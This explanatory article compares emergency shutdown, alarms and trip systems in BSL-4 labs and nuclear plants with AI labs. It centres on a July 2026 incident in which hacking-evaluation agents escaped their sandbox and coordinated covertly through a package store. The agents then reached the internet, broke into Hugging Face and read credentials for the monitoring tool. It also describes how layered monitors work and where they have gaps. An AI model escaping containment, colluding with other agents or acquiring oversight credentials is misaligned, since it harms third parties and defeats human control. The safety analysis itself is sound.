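# Emergency shutdown and lockdown in AI laboratories and high-risk research facilities

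## What has to be stopped, sealed or evacuated in an emergency

Emergency shutdown and lockdown are procedures for stopping work, sealing the site and moving people to safety at a facility that handles something dangerous. Nuclear plants, offshore platforms and high-containment biological laboratories have had them for decades, but AI companies are newer to them. In July 2026, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Much like a laboratory after a leak, OpenAI then had to find out what had escaped, stop the work, close the openings and decide what it could safely restart.

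Stopping, sealing and evacuating are separate acts, and one can make another harder. Sealing a laboratory may trap people inside, and the process that caused an evacuation may still be running after everyone has left.

### A BSL-4 suite and an AI research cluster

US guidelines sort laboratory work with microbes into four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a bench and a sink. Level 4 (BSL-4) covers agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, says the levels describe the containment a piece of work needs, not a type of building. It gives the example of anthrax bacteria, which call for level 2 in diagnostic work but level 3 in experiments that put them into the air. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological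 and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a digest of the current US guidelines by ABSA International, the association of biosafety professionals, places work at level 4 when an agent can infect laboratory staff through the air, often kills, and has no vaccine or treatment, or when it is related to such an agent and nobody knows how it spreads.

A continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling seals a BSL-4 suite off from the rest of its building. The suite has its own ventilation, which never recirculates air. Fans keep the pressure inside lower than outside, so air flows inward through any gap. US federal inspectors use the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* to check, among other things, that incoming air passes through one fine-particle filter and outgoing air through two in a row.

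The workers wear one-piece suits that a hose fills with filtered air. The pressure is higher in the suit than in the room, so a small tear blows air out instead of letting virus in. To move about, they unplug from one hose and plug into the next. They leave through a chemical shower that disinfects the suit, then a "dirty" changing room, an ordinary shower and a clean changing room. The two doors of the chemical shower have an interlock, a device that prevents one action while another condition holds. At the National Institutes of Health suite in Fort Detrick, Maryland, a worker has to close one door and wait for an inflatable seal to fill the gap around its frame before opening the other.

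An AI research cluster is a large set of networked computers on which a company trains models, stores their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them to see what they can do. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. In many tests the model works as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a terminal in a series of steps until it finishes a task or stops without finishing it.

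At the time of the July incident, OpenAI's agents acted inside sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, each run had its own software container, and OpenAI set the limits on network traffic separately. Agents often need to install software, so the containers fetched packages from an internal store instead of the public internet. Some runs could also browse the web through a central service that restricted where they could go.

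The package store was this cluster's closest equivalent to an airlock, an opening that the work needed, with rules on what could pass through. Containment failed there when agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart left notes for one another in the store and later reached the internet through it. OpenAI has since removed the store from that environment. The pattern is familiar in biosafety. GAO concluded that laboratory accidents are rare and result mostly from human error or the failure of systems, including safety equipment.

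### Seven terms, and how they conflict

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An occurrence that has harmed, or is about to harm, something the facility has to protect | A worker finds a hole in a glove after handling Ebola virus |
| Alarm | A signal that a dangerous condition may exist; it stops nothing by itself | A screen outside the suite shows air pressure out of range |
| Trip | An automatic or manual action that takes a process to its safe state, the condition in which people can leave it without causing harm | Control rods drop into a reactor core and end the chain reaction |
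| Lockdown | Closing doors, air paths or network links so that a hazard or a person cannot pass | A company cuts outbound traffic from its test machines |
| Evacuation | Moving people out of danger | Staff leave a burning building |
| Pause | A stop that people intend to lift once some condition holds | A company halts a test until it has repaired the sandbox |
| Recall | Getting back something that has already left | A laboratory asks the recipients of a mislabelled vial to return it |

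Evacuation and lockdown conflict most openly. A fire calls people out and a leak calls for closed doors, and a fire in a BSL-4 suite calls for both at once. Designers deal with this by making the way out part of the containment. Someone who leaves in a hurry still needs to disinfect the suit, so CDC requires a fallback for emergency exits and for failures of the shower, such as a tank of disinfectant that drains by gravity. (What the doors do when the power fails is a design choice of its own.)

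An alarm can work without leading to a shutdown. On June 27, 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The run continued after on-call staff advised, according to OpenAI, that there was no need to stop it.

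A trip and a pause can be the same act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action. The monitor can halt the session and alerts the user, who may let the model continue if the halt was a mistake. The halt is a trip, or a spurious trip if there was no danger, and it also pauses the session until the user decides.

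Lockdown cannot contain material that has already left the facility or its network, so that material has to be recalled. On July 20 OpenAI blocked outbound network access for its research workloads. By then its agents had stored credentials and other material in an account on another company's platform, and OpenAI had to arrange separately to preserve that material and take it down.

### The phases of a response

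*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out the phases of a response. It begins by separating events, adverse events and incidents, a distinction that matters in any facility. An event is anything observable, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever its cause. Only some adverse events are incidents, and it often takes further analysis to tell which. NIST's 2012 guide divided response into a cycle of four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Incidents were rarer then, and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 version treats preparation and learning as permanent work that supports detection, response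 and recovery.

In practice, the response has six steps: detect, classify, contain, remove the cause, restore and report. A pressure alarm in a BSL-4 suite involves most of these steps. Staff check whether the reading is real, keep people out, repair the fault, and wait for the pressure to return to the required range before anyone goes in.

OpenAI went through the steps twice in July 2026 , and the first round did not contain the agents. Late on July 4 the package store crashed under the agents' traffic, and on July 5 the monitoring systems raised an alarm. Responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points and restarted the hacking evaluations on July 7. On July 8 agents were again leaving one another messages in the store, by a different method, and had reached the internet.

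The mistake was in the second step. Responders had classified the event as a compromised service, so they repaired the service. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the response did not understand at the time that agents were cooperating through it. The models restarted on July 7 included one that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was up, so the restart brought back much of the cause.

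The second round began with an alert on July 19 about unusual activity around the store's credentials. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day, before it knew the extent of the problem. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while investigating a break-in, which turned out to be the same incident. Containment then went much further than it had two weeks earlier. Responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began to rebuild the whole compromised cluster. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the model mainly responsible. It let other work resume case by case.

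OpenAI began reporting the incident before the response was over. It told Hugging Face on July 20, went public on July 21 and published its technical account on August 26. This fits the advice of Nelson and colleagues, who recommend sharing lessons as soon as they are identified. The incident also shows that response steps can overlap, since containment was under way before classification was complete.

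### What a facility protects

Engineers design a high-containment laboratory to protect its workers and the community outside. The laboratory also has to protect its research and the evidence of any incident, though this need mainly becomes apparent afterwards.

A single action can serve one of these and damage another. If a worker's air supply fails in a BSL-4 suite, leaving as quickly as possible is safest for the worker but most dangerous for people outside. The backup air supply is there largely to prevent this conflict. CDC requires enough backup air for everyone in the laboratory to get out safely, which gives workers time to shower before they leave.

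Sealing and cleaning can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, it wiped the agents' message board, which OpenAI calls a side effect, and the agents lost access to their shared notes for a few days. Investigators could also have lost the record of who had written what, but responders had preserved the store's contents when they took it offline. This is presumably how OpenAI could later date the first note to May 12. A laboratory runs the same risk if it disinfects a room before anyone has taken samples.

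Research may also have to stop. After the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for every frontier model run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI says the tighter security cost it a great deal and delayed research. People who have to order a stop know about such losses beforehand, which is a reason to expect them to hesitate, especially when they would bear the loss themselves to protect outsiders.

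### Where the comparison breaks

AI companies can learn from laboratories and reactors, which have decades more experience with false alarms, jammed doors and late orders. The problem is broadly similar. In both cases, staff have to open the boundary that contains a hazard to do their work, they rely on instruments to know its condition, and someone may have to stop everything before they know all the facts.

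An AI kill switch, in the broad sense, is any mechanism that stops an AI system from running or acting. It can work at several layers, from a single session to the power supply. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

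The AI company can probably shut down more easily than the laboratory. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." Cutting the power to a BSL-4 suite would stop the fans that hold the air in and leave the virus as infectious as before. To make the suite safe, people have to close the vials, disinfect the surfaces and leave in the right order. An AI cluster also has few people inside whom the models could harm at close quarters. The people at risk in July were the owners of other companies' systems.

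Software is hard to shut down once it has spread. Powerful AI systems run across many machines, so no single switch can turn them off, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), and Vermeer thinks a global cut-off would be almost impossible. A virus needs a host to multiply, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied to anywhere with storage space and a connection. Even a single company can easily miss a copy. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload of the implicated model family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another saved version still in use.

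Agents also search for another way out when one is closed, unlike a virus in a laboratory. OpenAI's agents had a new way out within days of the first repair, so a fix that would have been sufficient against a passive hazard delayed them only briefly.

They are also fast. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog account based on Hugging Face's report, gives 17,613 recorded actions over about four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. A supervisor can usually take ten minutes to check a doubtful pressure reading outside a BSL-4 suite without losing anything, because nobody goes in meanwhile. Ten minutes spent checking a doubtful alert during the July incident would have allowed, on average, another 27 actions.

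## Alarms: when a warning is strong enough to act on

An alarm's usefulness depends on what people do in the minutes after it goes off, when they rarely know whether the danger is real. Stopping work at every alarm is expensive, but a facility that waits for proof may first learn of an accident from its victims, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A facility can make the choice easier by deciding beforehand who gets the alarm and how likely a danger has to be before somebody stops the work.

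### From a sensor to a person

An alarm starts with a sensor, such as the gauge that compares the air pressure inside and outside a BSL-4 suite, or with a monitor, a program that tracks what another system is doing. Engineers set the alarm threshold, the reading at which the alarm goes off, and give each alarm a severity level. A low-severity alarm leaves a message for staff to read in the morning, while a high-severity one sends a page, a call or message insistent enough to wake whoever is on duty.

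The page should go to one named person, because if it goes to a whole team, everyone can assume that a colleague is handling it. That person acknowledges the page, usually by pressing a button, to record that they have taken on the problem. If nobody acknowledges it within a few minutes, the system pages someone else. Acknowledging an alarm often also silences it, even though the problem that triggered it remains. People tired of the noise may silence an alarm in advance, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig did before the 2010 blowout.

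Since the July incident, OpenAI has been building a chain of this kind for its research models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alarms, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those paged may end the experiment. A separate rule covers what they must do if they cannot tell whether the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a final escalation step in which the system automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

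### The four US nuclear emergency classes

Severity levels only help if people can assign them quickly. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The plant did not declare a general emergency until almost three and a half hours after the accident began. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its emergency planning rules the following year, and plants now sort emergencies into four classes.

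| Class | Condition of the plant | Typical trigger, from the power supply to safety equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may be deteriorating, but nobody expects a release that calls for an outside response | No off-site power for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has deteriorated substantially, or may do so; any release should be a small fraction of the dose at which authorities protect the public | Only one power source left for 15 minutes |
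| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will; dangerous doses should not extend beyond the site boundary | No power from any source for 15 minutes |
| General Emergency | Core damage has begun or is imminent and containment may fail; dangerous doses may extend beyond the site | A prolonged loss of all power |

The triggers in the last column come from guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's US association. Each is an emergency action level, an observable condition that the plant has assigned to a class in advance. Operators read the instruments, find the matching line and declare the class, even if they do not know why the power failed.

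NRC rules require a nuclear plant to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available to operators, whether or not anyone has understood them. The plant then has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The NRC warns plants against treating the first 15 minutes as a grace period for repairing the fault to avoid a declaration. Declaring an emergency brings in people and warns the neighbours while there is still time for them to act. It does not shut down the reactor, which a separate automatic system usually does.

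AI companies have had nothing so settled. OpenAI says it is developing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get around a boundary, or unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. Following the nuclear example, one rule might be that if any agent reaches the internet from an environment that should have no access, staff stop every run in that environment. They could do this without first working out what the agent was trying to do. But a list of triggers covers only what somebody has thought of. Reactor engineers have studied much the same few designs for decades, whereas OpenAI was surprised to find agents leaving notes for one another in a package store.

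### How likely a danger has to be

Some alarms aren't on any list, so someone has to judge whether to stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the staff know so far. The action threshold is the value of p at which stopping becomes the better choice. It follows from C, the loss from a needless stop, and H, the harm from letting a real danger continue.

If they stop, they lose C when there was no danger, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If they carry on, they lose H when the danger was real, so the expected loss is p × H. Stopping is better when

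p × H > (1 − p) × C

and solving for p gives

p > C / (C + H).

If a needless stop costs $2 million and failing to make a necessary one does $200 million of harm, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a real emergency exceeds 2/202, or about 1%. At that threshold, 99 stops in 100 would be needless and the company would still break even. Staff who have ordered three needless stops in a row may feel that they are bad at their job, even though a good policy would produce the same record.

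In the formula, a stop is all or nothing, but a narrow stop has a much lower threshold. If halting a single run costs $20,000, staff should do it when the chance of real danger exceeds 0.01%. This is a reason to have several steps available, so staff can take the cheap one early and keep the expensive one for when they know more.

It also assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If nine-tenths of the damage has happened, only $20 million of it is left to prevent, and the threshold rises to about 9%. Delay therefore makes a stop less useful and harder to justify.

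The figure for H is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a disaster that has not happened, and a company may be tempted to count only its own share. If the company would bear $10 million of the $200 million loss and counts only that, it will not stop until the danger is about 17% likely, which is far too late for everyone else even if its arithmetic is correct.

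### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose an AI company carries out 10,000 agent runs a day, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, there will be one dangerous run every ten days and ten false alarms every day. Staff will therefore see about a hundred false alarms for each true one, and only 0.98% of alarms will be real.

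With the costs above, that is almost exactly the action threshold. A company that made a $2 million stop at every alarm would spend $20 million a day on needless stops and prevent $19.8 million a day in expected harm, so it would do about as well to ignore the monitor. If it stopped only the flagged run, at $20,000 each time, the needless stops would cost $200,000 a day and prevent the same harm. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but the cheaper response makes it worth having.

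Engineers can also make the alarms more useful by setting a stricter threshold, adding a check that each alarm must pass before it reaches a person, or planting a decoy, such as a fake password that no legitimate run has any reason to access. The table gives invented but plausible figures for each method.

| Design | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Dangerous runs missed |
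|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor above | 10 a day | One every 10 days | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Stricter threshold (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 1 a day | One every 11 days | 8% | 10 in 100 |
| The monitor above plus a check that passes 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | One every 2 days | One every 11 days | 15% | 11 in 100 |
| Decoy (catches 30%, wrongly flags 1 run in a million) | One every 100 days | One every 33 days | 75% | 70 in 100 |

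All three changes make an alarm more believable but cause it to miss more real dangers. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. Moving from the original monitor to the stricter one adds $1.8 million a day in expected harm from missed runs. It also removes nine false alarms a day, which saves $18 million if each would have led to a $2 million stop, but only $180,000 if each would have halted a single run. Decoys miss too much to work alone, but they cost very little to add to another monitor. OpenAI includes "deception-based tripwires" among its planned improvements.

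OpenAI relies mainly on successive checks, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four layers of them. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first is a set of small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible even if that causes some false alarms. Flagged activity goes to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, OpenAI adds an automated comparison with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

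OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers let through, to see what they miss. This should work for common kinds of misbehaviour, but the sample is far too small for rare dangers. On the figures above, a dangerous run that the monitor missed would appear in the sample about once every 55 years. Possibly for a related reason, OpenAI does not depend on the classifiers for its most sensitive work. Training runs of its frontier models and all internal use of its coding tool Codex go straight to the AI reviewer.

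How long staff should spend on extra checks depends on how fast the harm would grow. If $200 million of harm would build up evenly over 30 hours, and an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, every ten minutes of checking adds about $11,000 in expected harm. That is well worth it if the check could avoid a $2 million stop. If most of the harm would come in the first ten minutes, staff should stop first and check afterwards.

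### How people respond after repeated false alarms

The arithmetic assumes that people will answer the hundredth alarm as promptly as the first. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). They gave students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so those whose alarms were true a quarter of the time answered about a quarter of them. The rest mostly answered every alarm or none.

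Staff who behaved like this with the monitor above would answer one alarm in a hundred. Since they could not tell which alarms were true, a monitor that detected 99% of dangerous runs would lead to action on about 1% of them. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment. The students had no duty to respond and nobody would have died if they ignored an alarm, while an engineer on call could lose their job for ignoring one.

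Hospital nurses have such a duty. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses during 210 hours of work. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward called for no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one. The nurses may partly have been using good judgement, since they knew their patients and could guess which alarms were trivial, but the delay would also affect an alarm that mattered.

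Studies of the general public conflict on whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether its residents said they would take shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

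Deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers, though places with many false warnings may differ in other ways that put lives at risk. For a laboratory, the nurses are probably a better guide than county residents, who hear a few tornado warnings a year and may not keep count. An on-call engineer gets every alarm personally and quickly learns how reliable they usually are.

### The alarms of July 2026

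In OpenAI's incident, several alarms worked, but the response was still late. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report and are in UTC, seven hours ahead of the company's San Francisco headquarters.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4, late | The package store in the research cluster stops working |
| July 5, 19:50 | Responders find unusual activity during the recovery and open a security incident |
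| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt store comes online |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents, the first confirmed disclosure |
| July 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual activity in accounts on OpenAI's research network |
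| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents broke into Hugging Face |

The intrusion itself set off no alarm that OpenAI acted on. The alarm of July 19 came more than eight days after the first confirmed disclosure at Hugging Face, and it concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week. The two companies had even been in touch by then.

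After the alarm on July 19, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. The alarm came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, which may have slowed them. A nuclear plant would have had 15 minutes to declare an emergency, though declaring one is much easier than finding the right runs and ending them. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

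The agents remained active during the interval. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. OpenAI does not report that the agents disabled the tool, but a facility cannot rely on an alarm if the system being monitored can obtain the alarm's credentials. For the same reason, a laboratory's pressure alarm should not depend on the power supply that drives the fans.

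When the earlier warnings came, OpenAI misjudged how dangerous the agents' behaviour was. Alarm fatigue does not explain the June 27 decision well, because the alarm was true and responders had looked into it, yet staff advised against stopping. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month earlier, and had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

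This matters for the formula because p is the probability of danger, not the probability that the sensor is right. Responders on June 27 could be certain that the activity was real and still think it harmless. If stopping that one run would have cost $100,000 and the possible harm was $200 million, they needed to be about 99.95% sure that it was harmless before letting it continue. Both figures are guesses, and hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was on the day. But even if the possible harm had been a tenth as large, they would have needed to be 99.5% sure, which is a lot of confidence to have in agents that were already doing something nobody had planned. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

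### OpenAI's claim of a day's warning

OpenAI stated in its August report that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, had it been running in July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. During the real incident, OpenAI had not switched these monitors on for its internal hacking evaluations, so they detected nothing there.

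OpenAI carried out the replay itself, and no outside group has published a validation of it. The best-known outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), aimed instead to understand how the agents had behaved. The reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, though Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR and Redwood later tested the monitoring system. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that they found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has repaired, but that they have not verified the repairs.

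A replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and the system is therefore more likely to recognise it. An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody had designed the monitors around it. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is a single case, and it too is OpenAI's own account.

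Detection may become harder with other models. Much of the monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. The company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. This closes the July gap, but the company says little about how many dangerous runs the monitors would miss.

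If the replay is right, 30 hours would probably have been enough, because responders as slow as those of July 19 would have begun stopping the runs with about a day left. This assumes that whoever answered the page would have decided to stop the runs, which the staff on call on June 27 did not do.

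## Automatic shutdown and the safe state

Many industrial plants have equipment that stops a process automatically when the pressure in a pipe or the power of a reactor passes a fixed limit, without waiting for the person on call to decide. People find out the cause afterwards. The equipment may sit idle for years before anyone needs it, so nobody can be certain that it still works. Its designers also have to judge correctly, long in advance, that the state it leads to is safer than the one before, and at Chernobyl they got this wrong.

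### Sensor, logic and final element

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a trip system as one that detects when a process has passed a limit and acts in time to keep the process in a safe state or return it to one. Engineers call the equipment a safety instrumented system. The definition in IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, covers any combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements that carries out a safety function, according to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*.

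A sensor takes a reading, a logic solver compares it with the limit, and a final element, such as a valve, physically changes the process. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline that can withstand 139 bar up to a certain point along its length but only 48 bar beyond it. Three sensors measure the pressure. If at least two read 48 bar, the logic solver closes two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow on its own.

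The plant also has an ordinary control system, which keeps the pressure where the operators want it. The trip is needed when that system fails, so the two should share as few parts as possible. If they shared a sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would let the pressure climb and the trip would not activate. According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, engineers must consider separating the sensors, final elements, logic solvers and wiring to comply with IEC 61511.

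Engineers usually design shutdown systems so that a loss of power causes a trip instead of preventing one. For instance, compressed air may hold a valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the air fails. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) covers the loss of electricity, compressed air or a control signal, but not faults inside an instrument. These faults are harder to make safe because a faulty sensor may keep sending a believable reading.

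After a trip, a person normally has to reset the system before the process can start again. HSE accepts self-resetting trips only if the plant's operator can justify them, presumably because the process could restart with the fault still there. An interlock resets itself as soon as the condition that triggered it ends.

### What a scram leaves running

The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* divides the trip system of a common US reactor design into instruments, logic, circuit breakers and control rods. The instruments measure quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure of its cooling water, and send signals to two separate sets of logic, called trains. If either train detects that enough readings have passed a limit, it opens a circuit breaker, which cuts the current to the mechanisms holding up the rods. Between 40 and 60 clusters of rods then fall into the core under their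 own weight and, within a few seconds, absorb enough neutrons to end the chain reaction.

The core goes on producing heat. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments, and these continue to decay whatever the operators do. A textbook approximation by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives this decay heat as a share of the reactor's full power:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.062 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

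Here t is the number of seconds since the scram and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running before it. After a year of operation, decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after the scram, 1% after an hour and 0.44% after a day. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, decay heat after a day is 13 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour.

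At Three Mile Island, the control rods dropped as intended within seconds of the first fault, but about half the core melted over the following hours for lack of cooling water. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for their cooling, and three cores melted. US regulations (eCFR) therefore refer both to shutting a reactor down and to the ability to "maintain it in a safe shutdown condition".

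HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power or isolating part of a plant, from active ones that have to keep running, such as emergency cooling. In a reactor, dropping the control rods is passive, while cooling the core is usually active. An active measure is only as reliable as its supplies of power and water, so HSE counts them as part of the protective system.

### How often a trip fails

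A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, because it would prevent a trip and nobody learns of it until the next test or emergency. If such failures occur at a rate of λ per year and tests are T years apart, the probability that the equipment has failed rises from close to zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, with an average of λT/2.

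This average is the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is a real emergency that calls for a trip. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it is also the fraction of time that the trip is out of action. With 0.02 failures a year and yearly tests, the probability is 0.01, so the plant is unprotected for about three and a half days a year on average, and its operators do not know which days.

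A second channel, meaning a second copy of the equipment, helps a great deal. With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can cause the trip, so the system fails only if both have failed. The probability of that at time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval, or about 0.00013. With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails if any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as high, at (λT)² or 0.0004. Ye gives a general formula for any system of N channels in which M have to agree:

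N! / [(M − 1)! × (N − M + 2)!] × (λT)^(N − M + 1)

The approximation holds only if λT is much smaller than 1, and it covers only one part of the system. The whole trip fails if its sensors, logic or final elements fail, so engineers add the three failure probabilities. Spending money on a third sensor helps little if the valve is the part most likely to fail.

Voting affects spurious trips differently. Suppose each channel sends a false signal once in ten years and takes three days to repair. One-out-of-two voting doubles the rate of spurious trips to one in five years, because either channel can cause one. With two-out-of-three voting, a spurious trip occurs only if a second channel sends a false signal while the first is still under repair. If s is the yearly rate of false signals per channel and r is the repair time in years, this happens 6s²r times a year, or about once in 2,000 years.

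Ye says safety engineers often overlook spurious trips because each one leaves the plant in a safe state. But if a company accepts a high rate of them for the sake of safety, operators may lose trust in the system and bypass it, leaving the plant without a working trip. Each spurious trip also requires an investigation and a restart, which create new opportunities for mistakes.

### Failures with a common cause

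The formulas so far assume that channels fail independently, but real channels often fail together. A technician may make the same mistake in setting three sensors, or corrosive air may damage two valves from the same manufacturer. Engineers write β for the share of failures that affect every channel at once. These failures add about βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand, and extra channels do not reduce this term. In the example, a β of 10% adds 0.001.

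| Channels that have to agree | Failure on demand, all failures independent | Failure on demand, 10% common cause | Spurious trips, all failures independent | Spurious trips, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.01 | 0.01 | One in 10 years | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | One in 5 years | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.02 | One in 6,100 years | One in 99 years |
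| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | One in 2,000 years | One in 96 years |

A second channel makes the trip 75 times more reliable if the channels fail independently, but only nine times more reliable when common-cause failures are included. Common-cause failures also remove most of the reliability advantage of one-out-of-two voting over two-out-of-three. Because one-out-of-two voting produces about 19 times as many spurious trips, two-out-of-three is probably the better choice in most plants that can afford it.

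*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) recommends values of β above 10%, from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where a widely used handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The new values are based on some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. Rates varied greatly between installations, and some types of equipment had no common-cause failures at some sites, so six installations are a thin basis for an average. But if the new values are roughly right, operators of many plants have been overestimating the reliability of their duplicated equipment.

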